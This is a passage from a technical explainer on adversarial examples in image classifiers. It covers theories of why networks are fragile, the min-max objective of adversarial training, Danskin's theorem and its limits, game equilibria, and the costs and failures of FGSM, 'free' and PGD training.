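*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that random convolutional networks are just as fragile. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same weights at every position in the picture. The theorem covers networks that choose between two classes by the sign of their output. For a fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step whose length does not grow with n reverses the answer with probability at least 95%. If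 most of the values are not close to zero, ‖x‖ is roughly √n, so the step is about ‖x‖/√n long, as in the linear case.

The proof uses three facts about such networks, each true with high probability. The output has absolute value at most a, a constant, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. If the attacker follows the gradient for that distance, the output changes at a rate of at least 2C/3, and so by at least 4a/3 in total, which is more than a, so the sign must change. The full proof gets the same result with a single step.

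The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are random, drawn independently from the normal distribution that developers commonly use to start training.
- The number of layers is constant, which means that it does not grow with the size of the input.
- The activation function, the nonlinear part of each layer, is smooth. This excludes the ReLU but includes smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for the ReLU.
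- The layers do not become much wider from one to the next.

Earlier proofs had already covered random fully connected ReLU networks, and a 2025 proof covered random convolutional networks but required larger changes.

The first condition limits what the theorem can explain. "Most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights, but training searches for weights that a random draw would almost never produce. An untrained network also hasn't learned any correct answers that noise could change. The result suggests that networks are fragile when training begins, so their fragility may not need a special cause in the data. It doesn't show whether training removes that fragility.

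### How much of the input space belongs to a class?

Salvatore and colleagues also examined trained networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs, including meaningless ones, to which the network assigns that class a probability above 90%. To sample the manifold for "cat", they started from random pixels and followed the gradient until the network assigned "cat" a probability of 90%.

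They then measured how many dimensions the samples occupied, using the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the photographs in a class it was about 10, and a second method put their dimension at about 20. A standard ImageNet network gave more than 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for the photographs.

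A set that extends in almost every direction is likely to pass close to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of the set as an ellipsoid at a random position in n-dimensional space. If the ellipsoid has d dimensions and is large enough, its expected squared distance from a random point is about (n − d)/6. Each missing dimension adds 1/6, the variance of the difference between two random pixel values. With the sizes they chose for CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

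They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and these sets were farther from random starting points. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of the photographs. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, some samples were recognizable as horses, dogs or deer. Samples from the other networks mostly looked like noise.

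The link between lower dimension and robustness is a correlation. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy through separate mechanisms. Nobody trained a network specifically to reduce the dimension and then checked whether it became more robust, and the only causal argument comes from the ellipsoid model.

Part of the correlation may also come from how the dimension is measured. The search begins with random pixels, which vary in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change is enough to bring a fragile network to 90% confidence, the samples will still be almost random, and their measured dimension will be close to 3,072. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the search had to go, which is itself a measure of fragility. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, whose confidence is typically only 60–70% on test images they classify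 correctly, whereas that of standard networks is often at least 95%.

One of the 18 networks fits the theory poorly. Its robust accuracy was 43.21%, but the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can evidently become much more robust while some of its classes still extend through almost the whole space.

### Features that share directions

A hidden layer with d units can represent at most d features if each has a direction at right angles to all the others. Networks can represent more by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly changes the values the network computes for others. Interference usually does little harm because only a few features are active in any one image.

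When three features share a plane, with their directions 120° apart, the network's reading of the first is a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the features' strengths. An attacker can lower this reading by raising a₂ and a₃, without changing a₁. With hundreds of overlapping features, many small changes can add up to a large one. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that adversarial examples might arise this way, and two later studies tested the idea.

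Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition through the data, because rarely active features are easier to pack together. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped once, where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the non-robust network had twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

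Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real image network, so they compared ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of adversarial training. They tried to rebuild each network's internal activity from a small number of active features, using a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This worked better for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. The feature theory could also explain this result. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, each layer has fewer features to represent, so lower superposition could be a side effect of robustness.

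In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which they could calculate the true label after every attack. Each input consists of several groups of numbers, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest total. A small linear network compresses the input through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true one. When the layer was narrower, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell as more classes shared the same number of dimensions.

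The study also offers an explanation for transfer, where an attack made for one network also fools another. When the inputs were unrelated to each other, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. This rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into almost the same arrangement. PGD noise also closely matched the direction that the theory predicts, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. This match is less informative than it looks, because in a linear network that direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD would roughly follow with or without superposition.

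For tests on real images, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They tested whether the overlap between class directions could predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the new one. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional layer also cut clean accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 89.3%. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had a similar effect in networks without a narrow layer, where the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the last layer's effective dimension fell from 29 to 6.

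Overlap between classes therefore explains little in CIFAR-10 networks that have enough room for all ten classes. Overlap between features in earlier layers may still matter, but it is much harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, while Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be the main cause. Linear classifiers are evidence against superposition being the main cause, because FGSM fools them almost every time even though they have no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

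### Which explanations are compatible, and what would cure the problem?

Most of these explanations can be true together. High dimension lets many small changes add up, and near-linear behaviour makes the right combination easy to compute. Fragile features lead standard training to make the network sensitive in particular directions. Superposition and memorized label errors can add more sensitive directions. The measurements don't fit the idea that adversarial examples are isolated errors, or the claim that networks are vulnerable simply because they are too linear.

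The feature and superposition theories explain fragility differently. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it shares with other features. Gorton and Lewis think superposition could even explain the mislabelling experiment, if the noise consists of overlapping combinations of useful features.

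The theories also imply different remedies. If linearity were the cause, more nonlinear networks should help. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one such type, the radial basis function network, was less vulnerable, but adversarial training makes networks both more robust and more linear. If the cause is memorized label errors, cleaner labels or shorter training should be enough, without reducing accuracy. If the cause is fragile features, developers have to stop the network from using them, and it will lose whatever accuracy they provided. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this loss occurs in a simple model. Under the strongest version of the high-dimension argument, the only remedy is to eliminate ordinary errors.

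If the superposition theory is right, a robust network needs more room to represent its features, or fewer features. Gorton and Lewis expect this to reduce capacity, so a robust network would have to be larger to do the same work. Salvatore and colleagues would instead train networks so that each class occupies far fewer dimensions. We can't use the success of adversarial training to choose between these two theories and the feature theory, because the training appears to reduce all three suspected causes at once. A better test, which neither study ran, would be to reduce superposition or dimension directly in a full-sized image network, without adversarial training, and then attack it.

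## Why is the defence posed as a min-max problem?

Developers can train a network to resist attacks without knowing why it is fragile. They decide which changes an attacker may make, and then look for weights that keep the loss low under the worst of those changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a single objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The term L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ after the attacker has added δ to the image x. The inner maximization selects, for each image, the δ in the allowed set Δ that makes this loss as high as possible. The label y stays the same because the changes in Δ are supposed to leave the content of the image intact. E averages these worst-case losses over all the images the network might be given, though in practice developers can only average over a training set. The outer minimization is a search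 for the weights that make this average as low as possible. If Δ contains only δ = 0, the objective is the same as in standard training.

The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, for example with FGSM or PGD, and the defender tries to solve the outer minimization. Training on FGSM examples optimizes the min-max objective using a linear approximation of the loss, and training against several attacks at once makes the inner search more thorough. Earlier researchers had mostly tested defences against particular attacks, which left it unclear whether a defence would work against a new one. The min-max objective depends on the set of allowed perturbations, Δ, but not on how the attacker searches it.

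Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied decision rules that minimize the maximum risk. Robust optimization later applied the same principle to planning with uncertain data. A planner who doesn't know some quantity exactly assumes that it lies in a given set (Δ in adversarial training) and chooses the plan that does best under the worst value in that set.

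### The order of play

The developer chooses θ first, and the attacker then chooses δ with full knowledge of θ. This is the white-box setting, and it is the less favourable order for the developer. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) uses a few points on a line to show how much the order can matter. Half of the data lie at 0 and have the label −1. The other half are split equally between −1 and +1 and have the label +1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. The developer has only two classifiers to choose from. The "left" classifier outputs +1 below −½ and −1 elsewhere, and the "right" classifier outputs +1 above +½ and −1 elsewhere. Without an attack, each is wrong on a quarter of the data.

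Suppose the developer picks the left classifier and the attacker sees this. The attacker moves the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0. The classifier gets all of these wrong, and it was already wrong about the points at +1, so its error is 100%. If the attacker has to commit first, for instance to moving every point at 0 to +1 and all the others to 0, the developer can respond with the left classifier, and the error is only 50%. (The example depends on the restriction to two classifiers. A third one that always gave the same answer would have an error of 50% under any attack.)

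### Why random noise is not enough

A defence that needs less computation is to add random noise to the training images, so that the network learns to ignore small changes in general. This replaces the inner maximum with an average over δ. Since an average cannot exceed the maximum, a network with a low worst-case loss also has a low loss under random noise. However, a network with a low loss under random noise can still be easy to attack.

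In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on random noise with training on FGSM examples, using maxout networks for MNIST. After standard training, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. The error was 86.2% for a network trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and 90.4% for one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Both noise-trained networks were about as confident in their errors as the original network. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%. The comparison shows that the choice of noise matters far more than its size, though the 17.9% figure comes from the same single-step attack used in training and doesn't show how the network would do against a stronger one.

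Adding random noise to training images does not work as a defence because the noise's effects on the score mostly cancel out. In many cases it even lowers the loss, which makes the image easier. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for the hard examples among all the noisy versions of an image.

### An exact solution for logistic regression

For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in general, but for logistic regression it has a simple formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the margin be y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so the attacker wants the margin as small as possible. The best change is δ = −yε·sign(w), by the same argument as for the spam filter, and it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The min-max problem therefore becomes an ordinary minimization:

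min over w and b of E[ log(1 + e^(−(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁))) ].

(Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result, but their printed formula has the right sign only for y = +1.)

A small example shows how the penalty changes the best weights. Suppose that the two labels are equally common and that there are two features, independent of each other once the label is known:

- x₁ equals y in 80% of cases and −y in the rest.
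- x₂ equals 0.1y in 90% of cases and −0.1y in the rest.

The second feature is more reliable but ten times smaller. Standard logistic regression gives each feature a weight equal to its log-odds divided by its size, so w₁ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and w₂ = 10·ln 9 ≈ 21.97. The second feature determines every prediction, so the classifier is right 90% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 can lower every margin by 0.2 × (1.39 + 21.97), or about 4.67. The largest margin in the data, when both features agree with the label, is 1.39 + 2.20, or about 3.58, so the attacker can make the classifier wrong every time.

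With adversarial training, the best value of w₂ is exactly 0. If w₂ is positive, x₂ adds at most 0.1w₂ to the margin, while the attack subtracts 0.2w₂. A negative w₂ is no better. The margin is then 0.8w₁ in the 80% of cases where x₁ is right and −1.2w₁ in the others. Minimizing 0.8·log(1 + e^(−0.8w₁)) + 0.2·log(1 + e^(1.2w₁)) gives w₁ ≈ 1.09.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
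| w₁ | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| w₂ | 21.97 | 0 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 0% | 80% |

The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like L1 weight decay, a common penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Weight decay adds the penalty to the loss, so it keeps pushing the weights toward zero however well the classifier does. Adversarial training instead subtracts the penalty from the margin inside the loss, so once the margin is large enough, the loss is close to zero and the penalty hardly matters. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this difference was important in deep networks too. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on their MNIST network, but L1 weight decay on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data.

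### Danskin's theorem

Without a formula for the inner maximum, a developer needs another way to work out how to change the weights. The worst-case loss on one image is φ(θ) = max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). When θ changes, the worst δ usually changes too, so computing the gradient of φ might seem to require differentiating through the whole attack. That would not work for FGSM, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a limitation, since training could not account for how the attacker would react to new weights.

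Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, removes the difficulty under certain conditions. Suppose that Δ is closed and bounded, that L is differentiable in θ, and that its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The developer can find the attacker's best perturbation, δ*, treat it as fixed, and take an ordinary training step on the perturbed image. The attacker's reaction to a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the loss, because δ* already maximised the loss.

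As a one-dimensional example, let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. When θ is in the same range, the worst δ equals θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2, whose slope at θ = 0.5 is 0.5. Holding δ fixed at its worst value, 0.5, and differentiating the original loss with respect to θ gives the same slope, even though the worst δ changes with θ.

### Where the theorem does not apply

Deep networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. The least serious is that ReLU units have a corner at zero, so the loss isn't differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on such a point. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) sets out a more general version of the theorem that allows corners, but it still requires a true maximizer.

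PGD does not reliably find the perturbation in Δ that maximises the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that Danskin's theorem therefore "does not strictly apply", and relies instead on adversarial training working well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a case where the gradient at a perturbation that doesn't maximise the loss is zero, so the weights stop changing although the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller part of Δ, so the step at least makes progress against an attacker confined to that part. This seems right, but the loss elsewhere in Δ may rise.

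The third problem is that several perturbations may tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary for this case, that a step against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss as long as that gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. Cevher gives a simple counterexample in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0, so they all tie. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and a step against it makes θ negative, which raises the worst-case loss however small the step is.

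In the example with one weight, θ = 0 was already the best possible value, so no step could have helped. With a second weight, the gradient step can raise the worst-case loss even when a better step exists. Let the loss be θ₁δ + θ₂/2, so that the worst-case loss is |θ₁| + θ₂/2. At (0, 0), the attack may again return δ = 1, where the gradient is (1, ½). A step of size s against this gradient leads to (−s, −s/2) and raises the worst-case loss by s − s/4 = ¾s. Lowering θ₂ alone would have reduced it.

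The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, then wrongly concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. This is true for a smooth function, but |θ|, for example, rises in both directions from zero.

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, that uses several adversarial examples for each image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method combines their gradients with weights that add up to one, chosen to approximate the direction of steepest descent. In the two-weight example, averaging the gradients for δ = 1 and δ = −1 gives (0, ½), and a step against this lowers the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, the method made networks robust faster than PGD did early in training, but only in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization, a common layer that rescales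 the values passing through it. PGD training still did better in networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

The counterexample therefore invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the method fails. Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties can cause the same problem when a step is large enough to make another perturbation the worst one. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on PGD examples decrease fairly steadily throughout training, so most steps must have helped, at least against the attack they used.

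### How good are the maxima that PGD finds?

The case for using PGD as a stand-in for the true maximum rests mainly on Mądry and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 random starts per image. They tested five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on both standard and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

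The end points were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, and their perturbations were almost at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The inner problem therefore has many separate peaks of nearly the same height.

These results support using a single PGD run per image during training, since another starting point would probably have led to a similar loss. They also make it plausible that other attacks that follow the gradient of the same loss will not do much better. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, they can't rule out a higher peak that few starting points lead to. If one in ten million starting points leads to such a peak, 100,000 random starts have about a 1% chance of including one. In high dimensions, even a wide region can fill a tiny fraction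 of the perturbation set. A box half as wide as the set in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions fills only 2⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵.

Inputs with similar losses can also get different labels. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, using 20 random starts per image instead of one lowered the measured robust accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. For images close to a class boundary, a slightly higher loss was enough to cause an error.

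### What the objective guarantees

A cross-entropy loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, means that the correct label's probability is above one half, so no other class can have a higher probability. If the true inner maximum for an image is below ln 2, the network classifies the image correctly under every perturbation in Δ, including those that future attacks might find.

The average over images gives a weaker but still useful guarantee. If the average worst-case loss is ρ, then at most a fraction ρ/0.69 of the images can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more. With ρ = 0.07, for example, robust accuracy is at least about 90%. The guarantee never covers changes outside Δ, and if ρ is an average over the training set, it covers only the training images.

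This guarantee doesn't hold for the loss that PGD finds. PGD returns the loss at one allowed perturbation, which is a lower bound on the true maximum, but the guarantee requires an upper bound. A developer who trains a network until its PGD loss is close to zero knows that this attack fails, but can only infer from experiments like the one above that others will fail too. Proving the guarantee for a particular network requires an upper bound on the inner maximum, which certified defences are designed to compute.

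### High loss is not the same as an error

Even an attacker who could solve the inner problem exactly might miss an adversarial example. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that both sides care about whether the predicted label is wrong, and cross-entropy is only a substitute for this error. Developers use a substitute because the error jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient. Cross-entropy suits the developer because, with base-2 logarithms, it is never smaller than the error, so lowering it also limits the error. But the attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound on the error need not have any effect on it.

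Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 under one perturbation, with 0.10 for eight of the other classes and 0.09 for the last. The network still classifies the image correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.21. Under another perturbation, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong class gets 0.51, so the network misclassifies the image, but the loss is 0.71. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy prefers the first perturbation and concludes that the image is safe.

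Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead maximize the margin loss, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the maximum of this loss over all allowed perturbations is positive. The attacker searches once for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin loss, while the developer still minimizes cross-entropy on the perturbed input. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker and developer optimize different losses. On CIFAR-10, the new attack matched AutoAttack. Training with it gave robustness comparable to that of ordinary adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training.

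The paper's abstract states that using a substitute loss "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers", which is too strong. If the true maximum of the cross-entropy is below 0.69, no adversarial example exists, whichever loss the attacker uses. The objection applies when the maximum is higher, as it is for many images even in robust networks, because a high worst-case loss doesn't establish whether the attacker can cause an error. The practical effect can be small. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 46.8% under 30 steps with the margin loss. The new formulation also doesn't solve the search problem, since its guarantee requires the true maximum of the margin loss, and gradient steps can get stuck before reaching that maximum too.

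### Does the game have an equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, θ* for the developer and δ* for the attacker, such that neither can do better by changing only their own choice. If one exists, it doesn't matter who moves first. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that an equilibrium always exists in convex-concave games, where the loss is bowl-shaped in the developer's choice and dome-shaped in the attacker's. Other games may not have even a local equilibrium.

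A weaker kind of equilibrium, where neither side's gradient points to an improvement, does exist for smooth losses when both sides choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. But both sides may still be able to improve at such a point. In an example from Nouiehed and colleagues, one player minimizes −θ² + α² + 4θα over θ between −1 and 1, and the other maximizes it over α between −2 and 2. Both gradients are zero at (0, 0), but moving θ alone in either direction lowers the value, and moving α alone in either direction raises it.

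In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) prove that their training algorithm converges to the robust optimum in the convex-concave case, but they state that deep networks do not meet this condition. Even logistic regression fails it, because its loss is convex in δ as well as in w.

An equilibrium can still exist. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied linear classifiers with features that are independent given the label in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. They call a feature non-robust if its average size is no larger than ε. They prove that the game has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. The two-feature example above has the same structure. At equilibrium w₂ is 0, so the attacker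 gains nothing by changing x₂. The attacker can still shift x₂ by 0.08 against the label, which is just enough to cancel its average link with y, and the developer then has no reason to use it.

If the two sides take turns, they may never reach the equilibrium. Suppose the developer retrains completely on the attacker's latest noise each time, with a small penalty to keep the weights finite. Against the standard weights, the attacker shifts x₂ by 0.2 against the label. It now always has the opposite sign to y, so the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. The attacker reverses the shift, x₂ always has the same sign as y, and the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of every non-robust feature switches in this way or drops to zero, and that with enough such features and a strong enough penalty the weights never settle. This happens because the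 developer retrains fully against noise that is already out of date. In a linear model, small and gradually shrinking steps, with new noise at each one, do converge, because the worst-case loss is convex in the weights. No such proof covers deep networks, and *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) notes that existing theory on these equilibria deals only with toy models, such as linear classifiers on normally distributed features.

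Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on the attacker's goal. According to Balcan and colleagues, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that no equilibrium exists between a fixed classifier and a fixed attack when the attacker changes an image only if that would alter the network's answer. In the game Balcan and colleagues studied, as in standard adversarial training, the attacker changes every image.

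If both sides may choose at random, the order of play doesn't matter. In the example with points on a line, a developer who flips a coin between the two classifiers for each input gets an error of 75%, even if the attacker knows about the coin. An attacker who has to move first can also guarantee 75%, by sending each point at 0 to −1 or +1 at random. Meunier and colleagues prove that the two values are always equal for bounded losses, such as the error itself, under mild technical conditions. An optimal attack always exists, but an optimal random mixture of classifiers may not, in which case the developer can get as close to equilibrium as desired without reaching it.

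Adversarial training normally produces a single network, which need not be part of any equilibrium because the guarantee above depends only on the finished network's worst-case loss. The developer does need a best classifier to exist as a target. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), which starts from the same min-max objective, cites several proofs that one exists for two-class problems, provided the developer may use any classifier and the developer and attacker both optimise the classification error itself. A real network has a fixed design and trains on cross-entropy, so how close it comes to that classifier has to be tested experimentally.

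## How is adversarial training carried out, and how does it fail?

Adversarial training alternates between the two halves of the min-max objective. For each batch of training images, the training program attacks the current network to find perturbations that cause a high loss, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. The attack takes most of the computing time, so developers have tried hard to speed it up, but some of the faster versions fail without any sign in the training results.

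### One batch, step by step

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network in 2017 with a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, often 128 of them, and crop and flip the images at random.
2. Attack the images with seven steps of PGD from a random start. Each step takes one run through the network to compute the loss (a forward pass) and one run back through the layers to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (a backward pass).
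3. Run the perturbed images through the network once more with their original labels, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower the loss.

The program then discards the perturbations and draws the next batch. Seven steps of 2/255 add up to 14/255, so a value that starts at one end of its allowed range can almost reach the other end, 16/255 away. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. They ran PGD only once each time an image came up, because every image comes up again in the next epoch (a full pass through the training set) with a new random start.

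Standard training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. Each attack step adds one more of each, so k steps multiply the computation by about k + 1. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give this rule in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Their CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes with standard training and 5,418 minutes with seven PGD steps, or 6.9 times as long. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured a factor of 7.4 for seven steps and 2.3 for one step, using an ℓ2 budget. On a subset of ImageNet, seven steps raised the training time from 17.7 to 127.5 hours. For the full ImageNet dataset, Shafahi and colleagues cite two earlier projects that needed 53 and 128 GPUs.

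### The 2017 results

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. With standard training, the same design had reached 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under PGD. The MNIST network reached 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the study, which ran 100 steps of PGD from each of 20 random starts.

The CIFAR-10 network was more accurate under weaker attacks, scoring 56.1% under FGSM and 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues described its robustness as "still far from satisfactory". Later testing has largely confirmed their measurement. RobustBench lists the 2017 model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two percentage points below the original figure for the strongest attack.

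### Why small networks gave up

The same study tested how large a network has to be for adversarial training to work. The smallest MNIST network had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second, and a hidden layer of 64 units, and the researchers kept doubling these numbers. Even small networks learned to recognize digits with standard training, but when trained against PGD at a budget of 0.3, they learned to give the same answer for every image.

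A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and no perturbation can raise it. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss, so a network that is too small to get this loss below 2.30 by using the image does best by ignoring it.

Mądry and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why robust classifiers need larger networks. A standard classifier only has to separate the training images, which are single points, so a simple boundary may be enough. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image, which can require a much more complicated boundary. In their experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell as the networks grew. With standard training alone, larger networks were also somewhat more robust to single-step attacks.

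### False security from FGSM

FGSM needs only one gradient, so training on FGSM examples takes about twice as much computation as standard training. Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM examples to measure the success of this training in 2014. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets, networks trained only on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 at 8/255. After 23 epochs, it correctly classified 86.7% of test images perturbed with FGSM, about as many as such networks get right without any attack, but none of those perturbed with PGD. A developer who tested the network only with FGSM, the attack used in training, would have thought it was robust.

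The network can pass the FGSM test because training lowers the loss only at the point FGSM picks for each image. The loss surface can bend so that the gradient at the original image leads to a harmless point while the loss stays high elsewhere in the perturbation set, as in the two-pixel example that introduced PGD. At small budgets, the loss surface bends less within the perturbation set, so FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations and FGSM training works.

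### Reusing gradients

Shafahi and colleagues designed "free" adversarial training to keep several attack steps without the extra computation. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, but the PGD procedure above uses only one of them each time. Free adversarial training uses both. It trains on the same batch m times in a row, each time updating the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation the same as for standard training. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the previous one.

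With m = 8, the CIFAR-10 network trained in 785 minutes, almost exactly as long as standard training. It reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 87.25% and 45.53% for the network trained with seven PGD steps. Reducing m to 2 raised clean accuracy to 91.45% but lowered accuracy under the same attack to 33.41%. On ImageNet, the method took about two days on four GPUs.

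The small lead of "free" adversarial training over PGD training disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger test. RobustBench lists the "free" CIFAR-10 model at 41.47% robust accuracy, about 2.6 points below the 2017 PGD model. Researchers still use the "free" method when they need to train many robust networks with little compute, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

### One step from a random start

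The leftover perturbation was computed for unrelated images, so it is an odd starting point. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that it helps only because it isn't zero, and that random noise would work just as well. They therefore returned to FGSM, but started the attack from a random point in the perturbation set and lengthened its single step to 10/255, slightly more than the perturbation limit of 8/255. Projection then removes any excess.

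The comparison used the same ResNet-18 for every method, with two general techniques for fast training. One is a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that rises steadily from zero and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs needed. The other is 16-bit arithmetic where high precision isn't necessary. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
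|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

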